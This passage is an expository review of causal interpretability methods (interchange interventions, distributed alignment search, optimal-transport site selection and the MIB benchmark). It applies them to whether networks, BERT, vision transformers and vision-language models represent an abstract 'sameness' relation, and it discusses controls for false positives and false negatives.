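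In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) first record how each swap changes the answer in the high-level model. For the base with matching shapes and two smiles and the three sources described earlier, −1 means the answer should change from yes to no. Copying sameness of expression gives (0, 0, −1), copying the final answer gives (−1, 0, −1), and copying the first expression gives (0, −1, 0). They then swap each candidate site in the network and record how much the output probabilities change. A site with changes of about (0, 0, −0.9) would match B2 well.

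A technique called optimal transport matches all variables to all sites at once, dividing each variable's weight among the sites so that the total mismatch is small. The method then uses a second set of swaps to choose how many sites to use and how strongly to change them, and a third to compute the final score. It needs no gradient descent.

Chang and colleagues tested their method on the hierarchical equality task and report accurate interventions on a small number of whole units. Their interventions can combine units from anywhere in the network and change each by a different amount, which may explain why they worked better than the whole-unit interventions described above. DAS is still useful for refining the result. When their method chose the sites and DAS then learned the rotation, accuracy was comparable to that of a full DAS search, and the combination ran about 3.6 times faster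 on a task of adding binary numbers and 20 times faster on multiple-choice questions.

### What the benchmarks found

You can't tell how often a method works from its score on one task and one network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a common benchmark for language models, with fixed pairs of bases and sources and a private test set that method developers never see. For one task, the private set uses names that appear nowhere else, much as a face experiment would use new people.

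The table shows their results for two variables, the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question and the carried 1 in a sum such as 17 + 25. Each cell gives the IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. In the middle column, a training procedure chose the units.

| Variable and model | DAS | Selected whole units | Entire hidden vector |
|---|---|---|---|
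| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
| Carried 1, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 29 (35) |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |

DAS was the best method overall, as one might expect, since only it learned its directions from the high-level model. Its advantage was clear for the answer's position. For the carried 1, DAS performed at chance in Gemma-2 and had only modest success in Llama-3.1.

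The failure matters for faces because the carried 1 resembles B2: it has two values, depends on two inputs together, and is the step most people would expect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may contain no such variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. The scores don't distinguish between these possibilities, so a network could have a poor DAS score for B2 and still carry a sameness signal.

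Non-linear methods may do better on such variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains on the same benchmark from low-dimensional and non-linear transformations. But only one team entered that part of the competition, with two methods. The high scores on untrained equality networks are also a reason to run the same control before trusting the gains. On the benchmark's multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues came within 3.5 percentage points of full DAS in Gemma-2 without learning any rotation, so their method is a second check that takes little compute once DAS has found a site.

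## Tell a sameness signal from two stored expressions

A subspace can reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent for B2 even if it stores only the two expressions and a later layer compares them, because copying both expressions also copies the relation between them. To distinguish this from a stored sameness signal, the experimenter has to swap only part of the site.

### Two networks that pass the same swaps

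The first hidden layer of a network could just copy the expressions, so that g₃ = x₃ and g₄ = x₄. The next layer would compute max(0, g₃ − g₄) and max(0, g₄ − g₃), and from there the network would work like the hand-built one. The table compares the first hidden layers of the two networks.

| Faces | Copying network (g₃, g₄) | Hand-built network (h₃, h₄) |
|---|---|---|
| smile, smile | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
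| frown, frown | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| smile, frown | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| frown, smile | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Only the top row differs. If we keep the shapes matching and swap both units together, all sixteen combinations of base and source faces succeed in both networks.

Next, the base shows two smiles and the source two frowns, and we swap only the first unit, g₃. Both pairs match, so if g₃ carried a sameness signal, the answer would stay yes. In the copying network, g₃ becomes 0 while g₄ stays at 1. The later layers receive a frown and a smile, and the answer changes to no. A high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the first expression predicts the results of all sixteen swaps of g₃, including this one.

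In the hand-built network, the same swap replaces a zero with a zero, as does a swap of h₄ or of any mixture of the two. The site has the same activity for two smiles as for two frowns, so its activity doesn't show which expression the faces share.

This also limits how often swapping any part of h₃ and h₄ can give the answer the first-expression model predicts. The two matching bases have identical activity, so swaps from the same source give them the same answer. The model predicts opposite answers for them, so exactly four of their eight swaps succeed. For each mismatched base, the two matching sources are interchangeable, but the model again predicts opposite answers, so one of those two swaps succeeds. Swapping in the base's own combination always succeeds, and the remaining swap may or may not, so each mismatched base has two or three successes. The total is therefore between 8 and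 10 out of 16, whichever part is swapped. Swapping h₃ alone scores 9.

### The order of a difference

Besides sameness, the hand-built pair records the order of the expressions when they differ. The values (1, 0) mean a smile followed by a frown and (0, 1) mean the reverse, so anyone reading the two units could name both expressions in these cases. A probe that answered "the first face smiles" unless h₄ was 1 would be right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

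The network's second layer uses only the sum h₃ + h₄, so swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1) changes none of the later activations. By Harding's conditions, the pair bears information about the order, but the network doesn't use that information.

The formal definition of an alignment allows such leftovers. It assigns each high-level variable a set of units and a function from their activations to the variable's values, and this function can map several activations to the same value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the term "fiber" for the set of low-level states that share a high-level value. Here the fiber for B2 = 0 contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the fiber for B2 = 1 contains (0, 0). Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore hold that h₃ and h₄ together represent sameness of expression.

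That seems right for this network as it stands, although the pair isn't a pure sameness signal in the sense of containing nothing else. Turning the two activations by 45 degrees separates the two kinds of information:

s = (h₃ + h₄)/√2  and  d = (h₃ − h₄)/√2.

The coordinates s and d are both 0 for matching faces. For mismatched faces, s is 0.71 in either order, while d is 0.71 or −0.71 depending on the order. Swapping s alone passes all sixteen tests for B2, and swapping d alone never changes the answer. It therefore makes sense to look for the smallest subspace that still scores well before checking what else it encodes. The order could start to matter if someone retrained the later layers to report which face was smiling.

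### How to search inside a subspace

A trained network is unlikely to store each expression in a separate unit, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues apply distributed alignment search (DAS) twice. For the faces, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Learn a rotation R under which k coordinates play the role of B2, then freeze both R and the network.
2. Start a second rotation Q, which acts only on those k coordinates.
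3. Run a base and a source, apply R and then Q, and copy some of the resulting coordinates from the source into the base. Geiger, Wu and colleagues copy half of them.
4. Undo both rotations and let the later layers compute an answer.
5. Adjust Q to bring the answers closer to those of the first-expression model.

A high score means that the subspace contains a part that works like the first expression. If the network stores the two expressions separately, the experimenter should also find a part that works like the second. A stricter test takes the first expression from one source and the second from another, and checks whether the network's answer depends on whether they match.

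The test needs enough swaps on which the sameness model and the first-expression model predict different outputs. With two equally common expressions, the models disagree on eight of the sixteen combinations of base and source faces, so a part that held only sameness would score 50 per cent on the first-expression test. If the models agreed on 95 per cent of the swaps, the same part would score 95 per cent and appear to store the first expression.

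### The equality network does not split

Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran this search on their hierarchical equality networks. In the first layer, they took the subspace that carried the relation between the first two items and searched it for the first item alone. The scores for six combinations of layer width and subspace size were all 0.50 or 0.51, which is chance. They conclude that the networks encode an abstract relation and don't merely store the items.

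Only two of the six scores are informative. In the smallest case, the subspace had one dimension and half of it, rounded up, was also one, so there was no smaller part to find. In three others, the part had one or two dimensions, too few to hold an arbitrary list of four numbers in a form that a rotation could isolate. In the 16-unit network, the part had four dimensions, but the subspace around it scored only 0.90 for the relation. The best case is the 32-unit network, where a 16-dimensional subspace scored 0.99 for the relation and its eight-dimensional part scored 0.51 for the first item.

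These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training swaps. They would overstate a success, but they make a failure more convincing, because the search couldn't fit even the examples it learned from.

### The language model appears to split

The same search gave a very different result for BERT, the language model that Geiger, Wu and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences came from the MoNLI dataset. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, built it by replacing one noun in a sentence with a more general or more specific one. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car.

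The word "not" reverses the direction of entailment. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. Of the 2,678 examples, 1,202 contain such a "not".

This task has the same structure as the two-face task. The relation between the two nouns corresponds to B2, and the presence of "not" determines which way that relation counts, as B1 does. The rival hypothesis is that BERT stores the two nouns and compares them later.

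In layer 9, DAS found subspaces that behaved like the relation when swapped, with an accuracy that rounds to 1.00. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then searched half of each subspace for the identity of one noun. The table also gives the scores from searching the whole layer for that noun's identity.

| Dimensions | Relation | One noun, whole layer | One noun, half of the relation subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
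| 64 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

They describe the apparent relation as a "data structure" that holds two word identities. An experimenter who had stopped at the perfect scores in the second column would have reported a signal for entailment between words. (The published table also lists scores for a brute-force search over whole units, but all nine are identical to those for the equality network, which suggests a copying error.)

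Overfitting probably doesn't explain the 0.97 in the top row, because the search used 10,000 examples and choosing 32 dimensions out of 64 involves only 1,024 free parameters.

The choice of swaps is a greater worry. The article's main text places the noun in question in the first sentence, while its appendix places it in the second. According to the appendix, the replacement always had to be more general or more specific than the first sentence's noun. Suppose the base pair is "elm" and "tree", and the source pair is "flower" and "plant". Copying the word "plant" gives "elm" and "plant", where the first noun entails the second, but copying the relation from the source predicts the same entailment.

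The two models' predictions differ only for a word that changes roles, such as "tree", which is more general than "elm" but more specific than "plant". If such cases were rare in the swaps, a part that carried only the relation could have scored 0.97. Half of the largest subspace has 128 dimensions, and 64 were enough for a perfect relation score, so it was large enough. Counting the swaps on which the predictions differ, and scoring them separately, would test whether this happened. Until then, the split in BERT is likely but unproven.

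An earlier experiment gives it some indirect support. Geiger, Richardson and Potts swapped BERT's activity at one location in the third layer between every pair of MoNLI examples, about seven million swaps in all. They then looked for groups of examples within which every swap had the effect that the relation predicts. The largest group they found had 98 examples and involved only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset. A signal for the relation alone should work just as well between unrelated nouns, so the activity at that location may have depended on the particular nouns. But the search was quick and could have missed larger groups, and it covered a different layer from the one that Geiger, Wu and colleagues split.

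Success on new words also can't distinguish a sameness signal from two stored expressions. BERT got 2 per cent of sentences with "not" right before Geiger, Richardson and Potts trained it on such sentences, because it ignored the "not". After training on some of them, it got 90 per cent right on sentences whose nouns had not appeared with "not" in that training. That is good evidence of a general rule for "not", but a network could also follow the rule by storing two nouns and comparing them later. A network could judge new expressions correctly in the same way.

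### What a failed search leaves open

The BERT table shows that DAS can miss a better solution. A 64-dimensional part of the relation subspace scored 0.97 for the noun, but a 64-dimensional search of the whole layer reached only 0.94. The subspace lies within the layer, so the wider search could have found the higher-scoring solution. A low score for the first expression might likewise come from a poor search.

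Sutter and colleagues repeated the search for the first item in their own equality networks, using whole layers and flexible non-linear transformations as well as rotations. Accuracy on new swaps stayed near 50 per cent. With 1.28 million training swaps, even the non-linear search's training accuracy was at most 55 per cent. With only 1,000, few enough to memorise, it exceeded 99 per cent.

Yet the first item was apparently still present in the hidden activity. Sutter and colleagues compared this activity for 1.28 million random inputs and found no two identical patterns, and they got the same result when they repeated the test with ten random seeds. If different inputs always produce different activity, the items can in principle be recovered from it, unlike the shared expression in the hand-built network.

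Training had brought inputs with the same relations very close together. Among the inputs, the closest pair with the same two relations was about 0.085 apart on average, and the closest pair with different relations about 0.16. In the first hidden layer these distances were about 0.0006 and 0.011, so the ratio had grown from 2 to nearly 20. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this closeness makes it hard for their transformation to separate the items. They also found that a non-linear search had some success with the first item early in training, especially in the third layer, and less later. These results fit a network that gradually stops using the items separately, though they don't rule out some use that the searches missed.

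Rotations have a more specific blind spot. Suppose a single unit computes

u = 2x₃ + x₄,

which is 3 for two smiles, 2 for a smile and a frown, 1 for a frown and a smile, and 0 for two frowns. The next layer can compute

q = u − max(0, u − 1) − max(0, u − 2),

which is 0 for matching faces and 1 for mismatched ones. Swapping u passes every test for B2, and since u is a single number, no rotation can divide it further. But it stores both expressions. Subtracting 2 from the activation for two smiles turns the first smile into a frown, and the answer changes.

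To catch this, the experimenter can train a flexible probe to tell two smiles from two frowns using only the activity at the site, and test it on new people. If a well-trained probe fails, the site probably doesn't store the shared expression in any form, linear or nonlinear. If it succeeds, the site contains that information, but only a further intervention can show whether the network uses it.

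The search also needs a positive control. If the network compares expressions at all, the first expression must still be available separately in an early layer, before the network has combined the two faces. The experimenter can run the same search there, with the same number of dimensions and swaps. If the search finds the first expression in the early layer but not in the later one, the failure is much stronger evidence that the later layer doesn't store that expression separately.

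Finally, the result applies only to the layer tested. The copying network stores two expressions in its first hidden layer and computes h₃ and h₄ in the next, so finding stored expressions in one layer is a reason to test later layers before giving up on B2. Geiger, Wu and colleagues split BERT's relation subspace only in layer 9. In layer 11, the 256-dimensional search scored 1.00 for the relation and 0.88 for the noun, a wider gap than in layer 9. BERT may have finished comparing the nouns by layer 11, and repeating the split there would test this.

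## Apply the tests to models that see images

The equality networks that Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested received each item as a list of numbers. A model that sees images must separate the picture into objects and represent what each one looks like before it can compare them. The published study closest to the two-face task is Lepori and colleagues' work on vision transformers.

These models keep separate activity for each patch of an image, and attention heads in every layer carry information between patches. For each patch, a head computes a weight for every patch in the image, then combines information from the patches in proportion to those weights.

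### Four coloured shapes

Each image showed four coloured shapes in two pairs, one pair in the top left corner and the other anywhere else. Lepori and colleagues call this task relational match-to-sample (RMTS). It is the same as the hierarchical equality task, with B1 for the corner pair and B2 for the other pair. In an easier task, the images showed one pair, and the models only had to decide whether its two shapes matched.

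Two objects matched only if they had the same shape and colour. There were 16 shapes and 16 colours, making 256 possible objects. Each pixel's colour and each object's position varied slightly at random, so comparing single pixels would not work.

The researchers took models already trained on other images and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 6,400 images for each task. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on new images.

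| Starting model | Images in earlier training | One pair | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| None (random weights) | 0 | 80.5 | 50.1 |

CLIP learned by matching images to captions, and the ImageNet model by naming the objects in photographs. The other three learned from images without labels.

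### Attention moves from objects to pairs

For every attention head, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of an object's attention went to its own patches and how much went elsewhere. In the CLIP model trained on two pairs, objects attended mainly to themselves in the first half of the network, peaking in layer 3 (layers are numbered 0 to 11). Attention to the other object in the pair peaked in layer 5, and attention between the two pairs peaked after that. In the later layers, objects attended mostly to the background.

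This order matches the high-level model, which works through the items first, then B1 and B2, then the answer. DINOv2 followed the same order but compared the items within each pair later, in layer 8. The ImageNet model followed it loosely. DINO and MAE mixed the stages throughout.

Attention shows where information could have come from, but not how the model used it. DINOv2 showed roughly the same two stages on realistic pictures of objects on a table, where its accuracy was only 48 per cent.

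Another experiment gives better evidence that the order helps. The researchers trained models from random weights, rewarding them for attending first within objects, then within pairs, then between pairs. They also rewarded the models for keeping shape and colour in separate subspaces. Accuracy on two pairs rose from 50 to 94 per cent with both kinds of reward, but stayed below 55 per cent with only one. Performance also collapsed when they left out only the reward for attention within pairs. The stages can therefore help a model learn the task, though a pretrained model may still solve it differently.

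### Swapping one object's colour or shape

The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the models store the features they compare. They looked for one subspace that carried an object's colour and another for its shape.

Suppose the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, and the source image shows a brown object and an object of another colour. The correct answer for both images is "different". Copying only "brown" from the source into the orange cross should make the model answer "same". If the swap copied the source's answer instead, the model would still answer "different".

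These swaps worked in the early layers of the CLIP and DINOv2 models. From layer 5 on, CLIP's results were at chance or worse. The swaps also failed when they took the feature from the wrong object in the source, so the subspaces carry the features of particular objects.

The swaps for two pairs were less well controlled. In about half of them, the source's answer was also the answer the swap should have produced, so copying the final answer would have succeeded about half the time. Lepori and colleagues suggest this may explain why the scores stayed near 50 per cent in later layers. It can't explain the high scores in early layers.

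These subspaces correspond to the inputs of the comparison, A3 and A4 in the face task, and not to its result.

### Inserting features that no object has

A model could have memorised which of the 256 objects match. To test this, the researchers replaced the contents of the colour or shape subspace in both objects with new vectors. Inserting the same vector into both should produce "same", and inserting different vectors should produce "different".

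Vectors made by adding the features of two real objects worked best, and averages of two real objects worked to some extent. Vectors whose numbers were each drawn separately from the range seen in real objects had limited success, and completely random vectors failed. All the methods worked best in layers 2 and 3, just before the comparisons begin.

Memorisation doesn't easily explain the success with sums, because no object in the training images had those features. But the comparison fails with random vectors, so it is not fully general. The model may be able to compare only certain kinds of features, or such unusual activity may disrupt the later layers in other ways.

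### Flipping the judgement of one pair

In the most direct test of a sameness signal, researchers took one direction for "same" and another for "different" from the weights of a linear probe. They added the "different" direction to the model's activity for a matching pair, or the "same" direction for a mismatched pair, and checked whether the model's final answer changed.

This test can distinguish a signal for one pair from the final answer. The table shows what should happen when the experimenter changes the second pair.

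| Corner pair | Second pair | Original answer | Direction added | Answer if it changes B2 | Answer if it only pushes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | yes | different | no | no |
| different | different | yes | same | no | yes |
| same | different | no | same | yes | yes |
| different | same | no | different | yes | no |

The last column assumes that "same" pushes the output towards yes and "different" pushes it towards no. The two accounts agree on only two of the four equally common kinds of image, so a direction that merely pushed the output would have succeeded about half the time. In CLIP, the intervention succeeded reliably at layer 5, where attention within pairs also peaked. DINOv2 gave similar results.

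The result also counts against the hypothesis that the site stores only the features of each object. In that case, turning a red circle and a blue square into a match would need a different change from turning a green star and a yellow cross into one, and no single vector could do both. This argument depends on the changes from "different" to "same", so scoring those separately would strengthen it.

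As a control, the researchers added the direction for the relation the pair already had. This had little effect, so the flips did not come from just any disturbance to the activity.

After layer 5, the intervention quickly stopped working, although the probe remained accurate through the last layer. By then, the object patches were attending mainly to the background, so the model may have moved the result there. If so, changing the object patches would be too late to affect the model's answer.

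The intervention worked much less well in the ImageNet, DINO and MAE models. Doubling or halving the added vector didn't help in ImageNet or DINO, the only two of these models where the researchers tried it. The MAE model still answered 93 per cent of the two-pair images correctly, so good performance does not guarantee a sameness signal of this kind.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that these three models do not use one abstract representation of "same" and one of "different". The evidence does not establish this, because the direction a probe finds may differ from the one the model uses. They ran DAS for shape and colour, but not for the relation. Searching for the relation subspace and scoring it with interchange interventions would test all the models more strictly.

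### A different matching task

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested them on a different kind of RMTS. The model sees two sample images with a nonsense name, such as XXX, and must decide which of two further images, A or B, is also an XXX.

Both samples might show three objects in the order small, large, small. One option, the relational match, shows the same pattern with new objects. The other, the object match, reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the researchers report how often a model chooses the relational match.

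These patterns involve sameness, because in small-large-small the first and third sizes are equal and the second differs. But the task does not require judging whether two relations are both "same" or both "different", so B2 has no exact counterpart in it.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the relational match. GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 43 per cent. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose to 83 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5's to almost 100 per cent.

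In smaller models whose activity they could read, the researchers measured how similar each layer's activity was across the four images. They compared these similarities with two ideal patterns, one in which the relational match resembles both samples and one in which the object match does.

In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which chose at chance level, the similarities fitted the object pattern in every layer. In two larger models, the object pattern fitted better in the early layers and the relational pattern in the later ones. The change came about 45 per cent of the way through the 4-billion-parameter model and 30 per cent of the way through the 9-billion-parameter model. The 9-billion-parameter model also chose the relational match more often (89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the smaller one).

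Minegishi and colleagues interpret this as two competing circuits. Some of the competition comes from the measure itself, because the two ideal patterns have a correlation of −0.5. A layer that fitted one perfectly would score negatively on the other. Similarity, like a probe, shows only how a model organises its activity, so they also ran interventions.

### What the patched heads might carry

The researchers ran Gemma-4-26B on a trial in which the relational match was image A. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output from a run in which the match was image B. They made each replacement at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the model's preference for A over B changed.

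Most heads had almost no effect. Head 12 in layer 28, near the end of the network, had the largest effect towards B and cut the odds of answering A to just over a third of their previous value. Head 11 in layer 12 had the largest effect towards A. Minegishi and colleagues call the first a relational head and the second an object head. In five other models, a few heads again accounted for most of the relational effect, and the strongest was always in the second half of the network.

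The two runs differ in which letter is the relational answer. A head that carried only the output letter would carry "A" in the first run and "B" in the second, so swapping it would have the same effect as swapping a head that carried the relation. Source 1 solves this problem in the face experiment.

The researchers show every trial in both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one letter. Reversing the order doesn't address this problem, because the letter such a head carries would change too. They don't discuss this possibility among their limitations, but two of their other experiments are relevant to it.

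In one experiment, the researchers set the output of the strongest relational heads to zero. The table shows how often the model then chose the relational match, based on 60 judgements per cell.

| Heads set to zero | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest one | 87% | 100% |
| Strongest three | 50% | 100% |

The heads are necessary for direct answers, but accuracy would also fall to 50 per cent if the model had only lost the letter it was about to output. The last column shows that the model can still write the correct "A" or "B" without these heads when it reasons in words first. It could be copying the letter from that reasoning, though, so the heads might still carry the letter when the model answers directly.

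The other experiment used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the model must infer a rule from examples and output a grid of coloured cells. Zeroing the same three heads reduced the share of correct cells more than zeroing three random heads did. A second Gemma model gave the same result with its own relational heads.

This is better evidence that the heads do more than carry a letter, because the answers were grids. However, the random heads came from anywhere in the network, while two of the three relational heads in Gemma-4-26B were in layer 28, the second-to-last layer. Heads so close to the output may matter more for any task, so random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

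For now, the patching shows that a few heads help determine which image the model chooses. It doesn't show that they represent the relation.

### Keeping the right answer fixed

An experiment with a language model shows how to avoid the problem. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B sequences that followed one of two rules. The third item repeats the first under the rule ABA and the second under ABB. Given two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95 per cent of the time.

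The following made-up sequences have the same structure as theirs:

- ABA: cat dog cat, pen cup pen, sun hat …
- ABB: dog cat cat, cup pen pen, hat sun …

The correct answer to both sequences is "sun". If the experimenter copies activity that carries the rule from the second run into the first, the model should repeat the second item of "sun hat" and answer "hat". If the copied activity carried only the answer, the model would still answer "sun". The last word of each example is the same in both sequences, so copying activity at that position can't change the answer just by changing the word there.

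Yang and colleagues found heads in the early layers whose activity moved the model's preference in the predicted direction. At the third item of an example, these heads attended to whichever earlier item the third one repeated. Their output depended mostly on whether that earlier item was first or second, but it also carried some information about the word itself.

This comes close to an intermediate sameness variable. It has two values, depends on comparing items, and affects the answer without being the answer. Unlike in B2, one of the two comparisons always succeeds, so the heads only have to record which earlier item matches. B2 must also represent the case in which nothing matches.

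Removing the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers removed the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same drop. But they used only 20 prompts for the swaps, and their score measures a change in preference, so a head can score well without ever changing the answer.

The same idea would work for the task with images A and B. Suppose image A shows small-large-small and image B shows small-small-large. In the base, the samples share A's pattern, so the answer is A. In the source, the experimenter swaps the two images' patterns and gives the samples A's new pattern, small-small-large, so the answer is still A. Copying the samples' pattern from the source into the base should change the base's answer to B, while copying the answer letter should change nothing.

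### When training produces such a signal

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same two rules. To test for a rule signal, they averaged the activity at the third item under each rule. They subtracted one average from the activity in a new run and added the other. The flip rate is the share of runs in which the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires.

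The flip rate depended strongly on the training data. In one experiment, half the words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, so a network could recognise the rule from the third word without comparing anything. Its accuracy on new sequences of the same kind was almost perfect, but its flip rate was close to zero. When every word could fill either role, the flip rate was 98 per cent.

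The number of different words mattered too. With only 100 words and two rules, networks answered new sequences correctly, but their flip rate was 5 per cent. The rate was 95 per cent with ten rules, and close to 100 per cent with two rules and at least 500 words. Networks trained with few words also developed a high flip rate if training continued long after they had learned the task.

A low flip rate could mean that the network stores the rule in a form that a difference between averages misses. But networks trained with 100 words in fixed roles also failed when Li and Webb reversed those roles, which suggests that the networks had relied on the words.

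If the same pattern holds for photographs, a network trained only on smiles and frowns is less likely to develop a general sameness signal than one trained on many expressions. It would also make sense to test versions of the network saved at several points during training, because the signal may appear well after accuracy stops rising.

### What changes with photographs of faces

The experiments on coloured shapes made it easy to decide which activity to change, because each object fitted inside one patch in some models and exactly four in others. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide, a face 96 pixels across would cover at least 36 patches. With 768 numbers for each patch, one face would take up at least 27,648 numbers, and a full DAS rotation matrix for that many would have about 764 million entries.

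Lepori and colleagues kept the search small by learning one rotation and applying it to each of an object's four patches. During learning, they also shuffled the source object's patches, so that information from its top right patch might go into the base object's bottom left patch. This transfer can succeed only if every patch carries information about the whole object.

Faces are unlikely to meet that condition in the early layers, where patches around the mouth will carry more information about a smile than patches on the forehead. An experimenter could first swap matching parts without shuffling, mouth for mouth and eyes for eyes. Shuffling could then serve as a second test, since the layer at which it begins to work shows where information about the expression has spread across the face.

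Swapping matching parts requires the faces to have the same size and position in every image. If they don't, the experimenter can swap a larger region. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method like this for dots in charts, which replaces activity in the rows and columns that cover the dots in either image. For faces, a larger region would also include more hair and background, so the experimenter would need a control swap between two people with the same expression.

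A model may also fail to treat a face as one object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a probe can tell whether two patches belong to the same object, but it doesn't establish that this information affects performance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal weakens as the patches get further apart and is weaker for large objects. The signal is also less reliable at separating two objects of the same class, such as two faces. Before testing for sameness of expression, one could run this probe on the face images to see whether the model represents the two faces as separate objects.

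The next step would be to find the single expressions. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), a study of vision-language models, offers a way to prepare the images. It uses pairs of real images that differ in one meaningful property, such as facial expression, instead of adding random noise to an image.

For the two-face task, the base image might show two diamond-shaped faces, the first smiling and the second frowning, and the source image might show the same faces with the expressions reversed. The answer to both is no. Copying only the first expression from the source gives the base two frowns, so the answer should change to yes. Copying either the final answer or the sameness of the expressions would leave it at no. If copying the first expression works in the early layers and stops working later, the experimenter can look for B2 around the layer where it stops.

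The search for B2 should cover the patches of both faces and the background. In the shape experiments, attention between the objects was soon followed by attention to the background, so a model may store the result of a comparison outside the objects. A plain border around the faces would provide patches without facial features that can serve as a separate site.

Finally, the model needs to learn the task from photographs, because success on simple drawings is a poor guide to success on photographs. Lepori and colleagues tested their one-pair models on 1,024 realistic images of objects that varied in angle and distance and sometimes partly hid each other. CLIP scored 94 per cent without further training, but every other model scored between 48 and 53 per cent, about chance.

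## Check for false positives and false negatives

A search such as distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a sameness signal in a network that never uses one, or miss a signal that a network depends on. The score alone doesn't reveal either error, so the experimenter needs further tests suited to the possible problem.

### Searching a network that has learned nothing

DAS adjusts a rotation until the swaps give the answers that the high-level model predicts. In a large enough layer, some direction may change the answer as predicted just by chance, and the search will find it.

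Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested for false positives by running distributed alignment search (DAS) on networks with random weights, which scored 50 per cent on the hierarchical equality task. They kept the input at 16 numbers and enlarged the hidden layer. In small networks, DAS could not raise the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at all. When the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, the IIA rose, although the network still couldn't do the task. The trained networks in which they found the two relations had layers at most twice as large as the input, so this kind of false positive is unlikely to explain those results.

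It is hard to say what counts as a large layer for photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, far more than the 768 units in a typical layer of that width. However, a set of 40 photographs varies in far fewer ways. The experimenter should therefore run the same search, with the same photographs and swaps, on an untrained copy of the network. If that copy gives the same answer for every picture, a search that has no effect scores 50 per cent on balanced swaps, and any score above that comes from the search.

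The search may also memorise its examples. The experimenter can test this by using the random labels for pairs of people, suggested earlier as a control for the probe, in place of B2 when working out the predicted answers. Sutter and colleagues note that the CausalGym benchmark has already used random labels with interventions. Ten people make 90 ordered pairs, so a high score on the training swaps shows that the search can memorise 90 arbitrary labels. The score on new people can't be used to detect memorisation, because it should be about 50 per cent however much the search has memorised.

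### Control through a silent pathway

A search can also succeed at a site that the network doesn't normally use. To see how, add two units to the first hidden layer of the hand-built network. The unit r is 1 when the expressions differ and 0 when they match, but the later layers ignore it. The unit z is 0 for every input, but the later layers now use

q = h₃ + h₄ + 2z

instead of h₃ + h₄. Because z is always 0, the network's answers don't change.

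Suppose the experimenter searches only r and z. Swapping r alone never changes an answer, and swapping z alone replaces 0 with 0. But DAS can choose the direction that weights r and z equally. Swapping along that direction copies r + z from the source and keeps r − z from the base.

| Base faces | Source faces | r after the swap | z after the swap | q after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | differ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
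| differ | match | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the faces match in both inputs or differ in both, the swap changes nothing. All 256 swaps therefore succeed, and a probe can read sameness from r without error. But the network compares the expressions through h₃ and h₄, and deleting both r and z would not change any ordinary answer.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. According to a summary by Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of directly controlling the intended feature, which they called an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular evaluation methods, and that they depend on how one defines causality.

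In the example, the swap does control the answer, so r and z would be a good site for steering the network, but not for learning how it normally compares two faces.

### Activity outside its normal range

The silent pathway can be detected because the swap sets z to 0.5 or −0.5, values that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* is about this kind of activity.

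Unusual activity doesn't always mean that the result is false. As described earlier, swapping the sum h₃ + h₄ can set h₃ to −0.5, but the next layer uses only the sum, which stays at an ordinary value of 0 or 1. In the silent pathway, however, the later layers use z, which has the unusual value.

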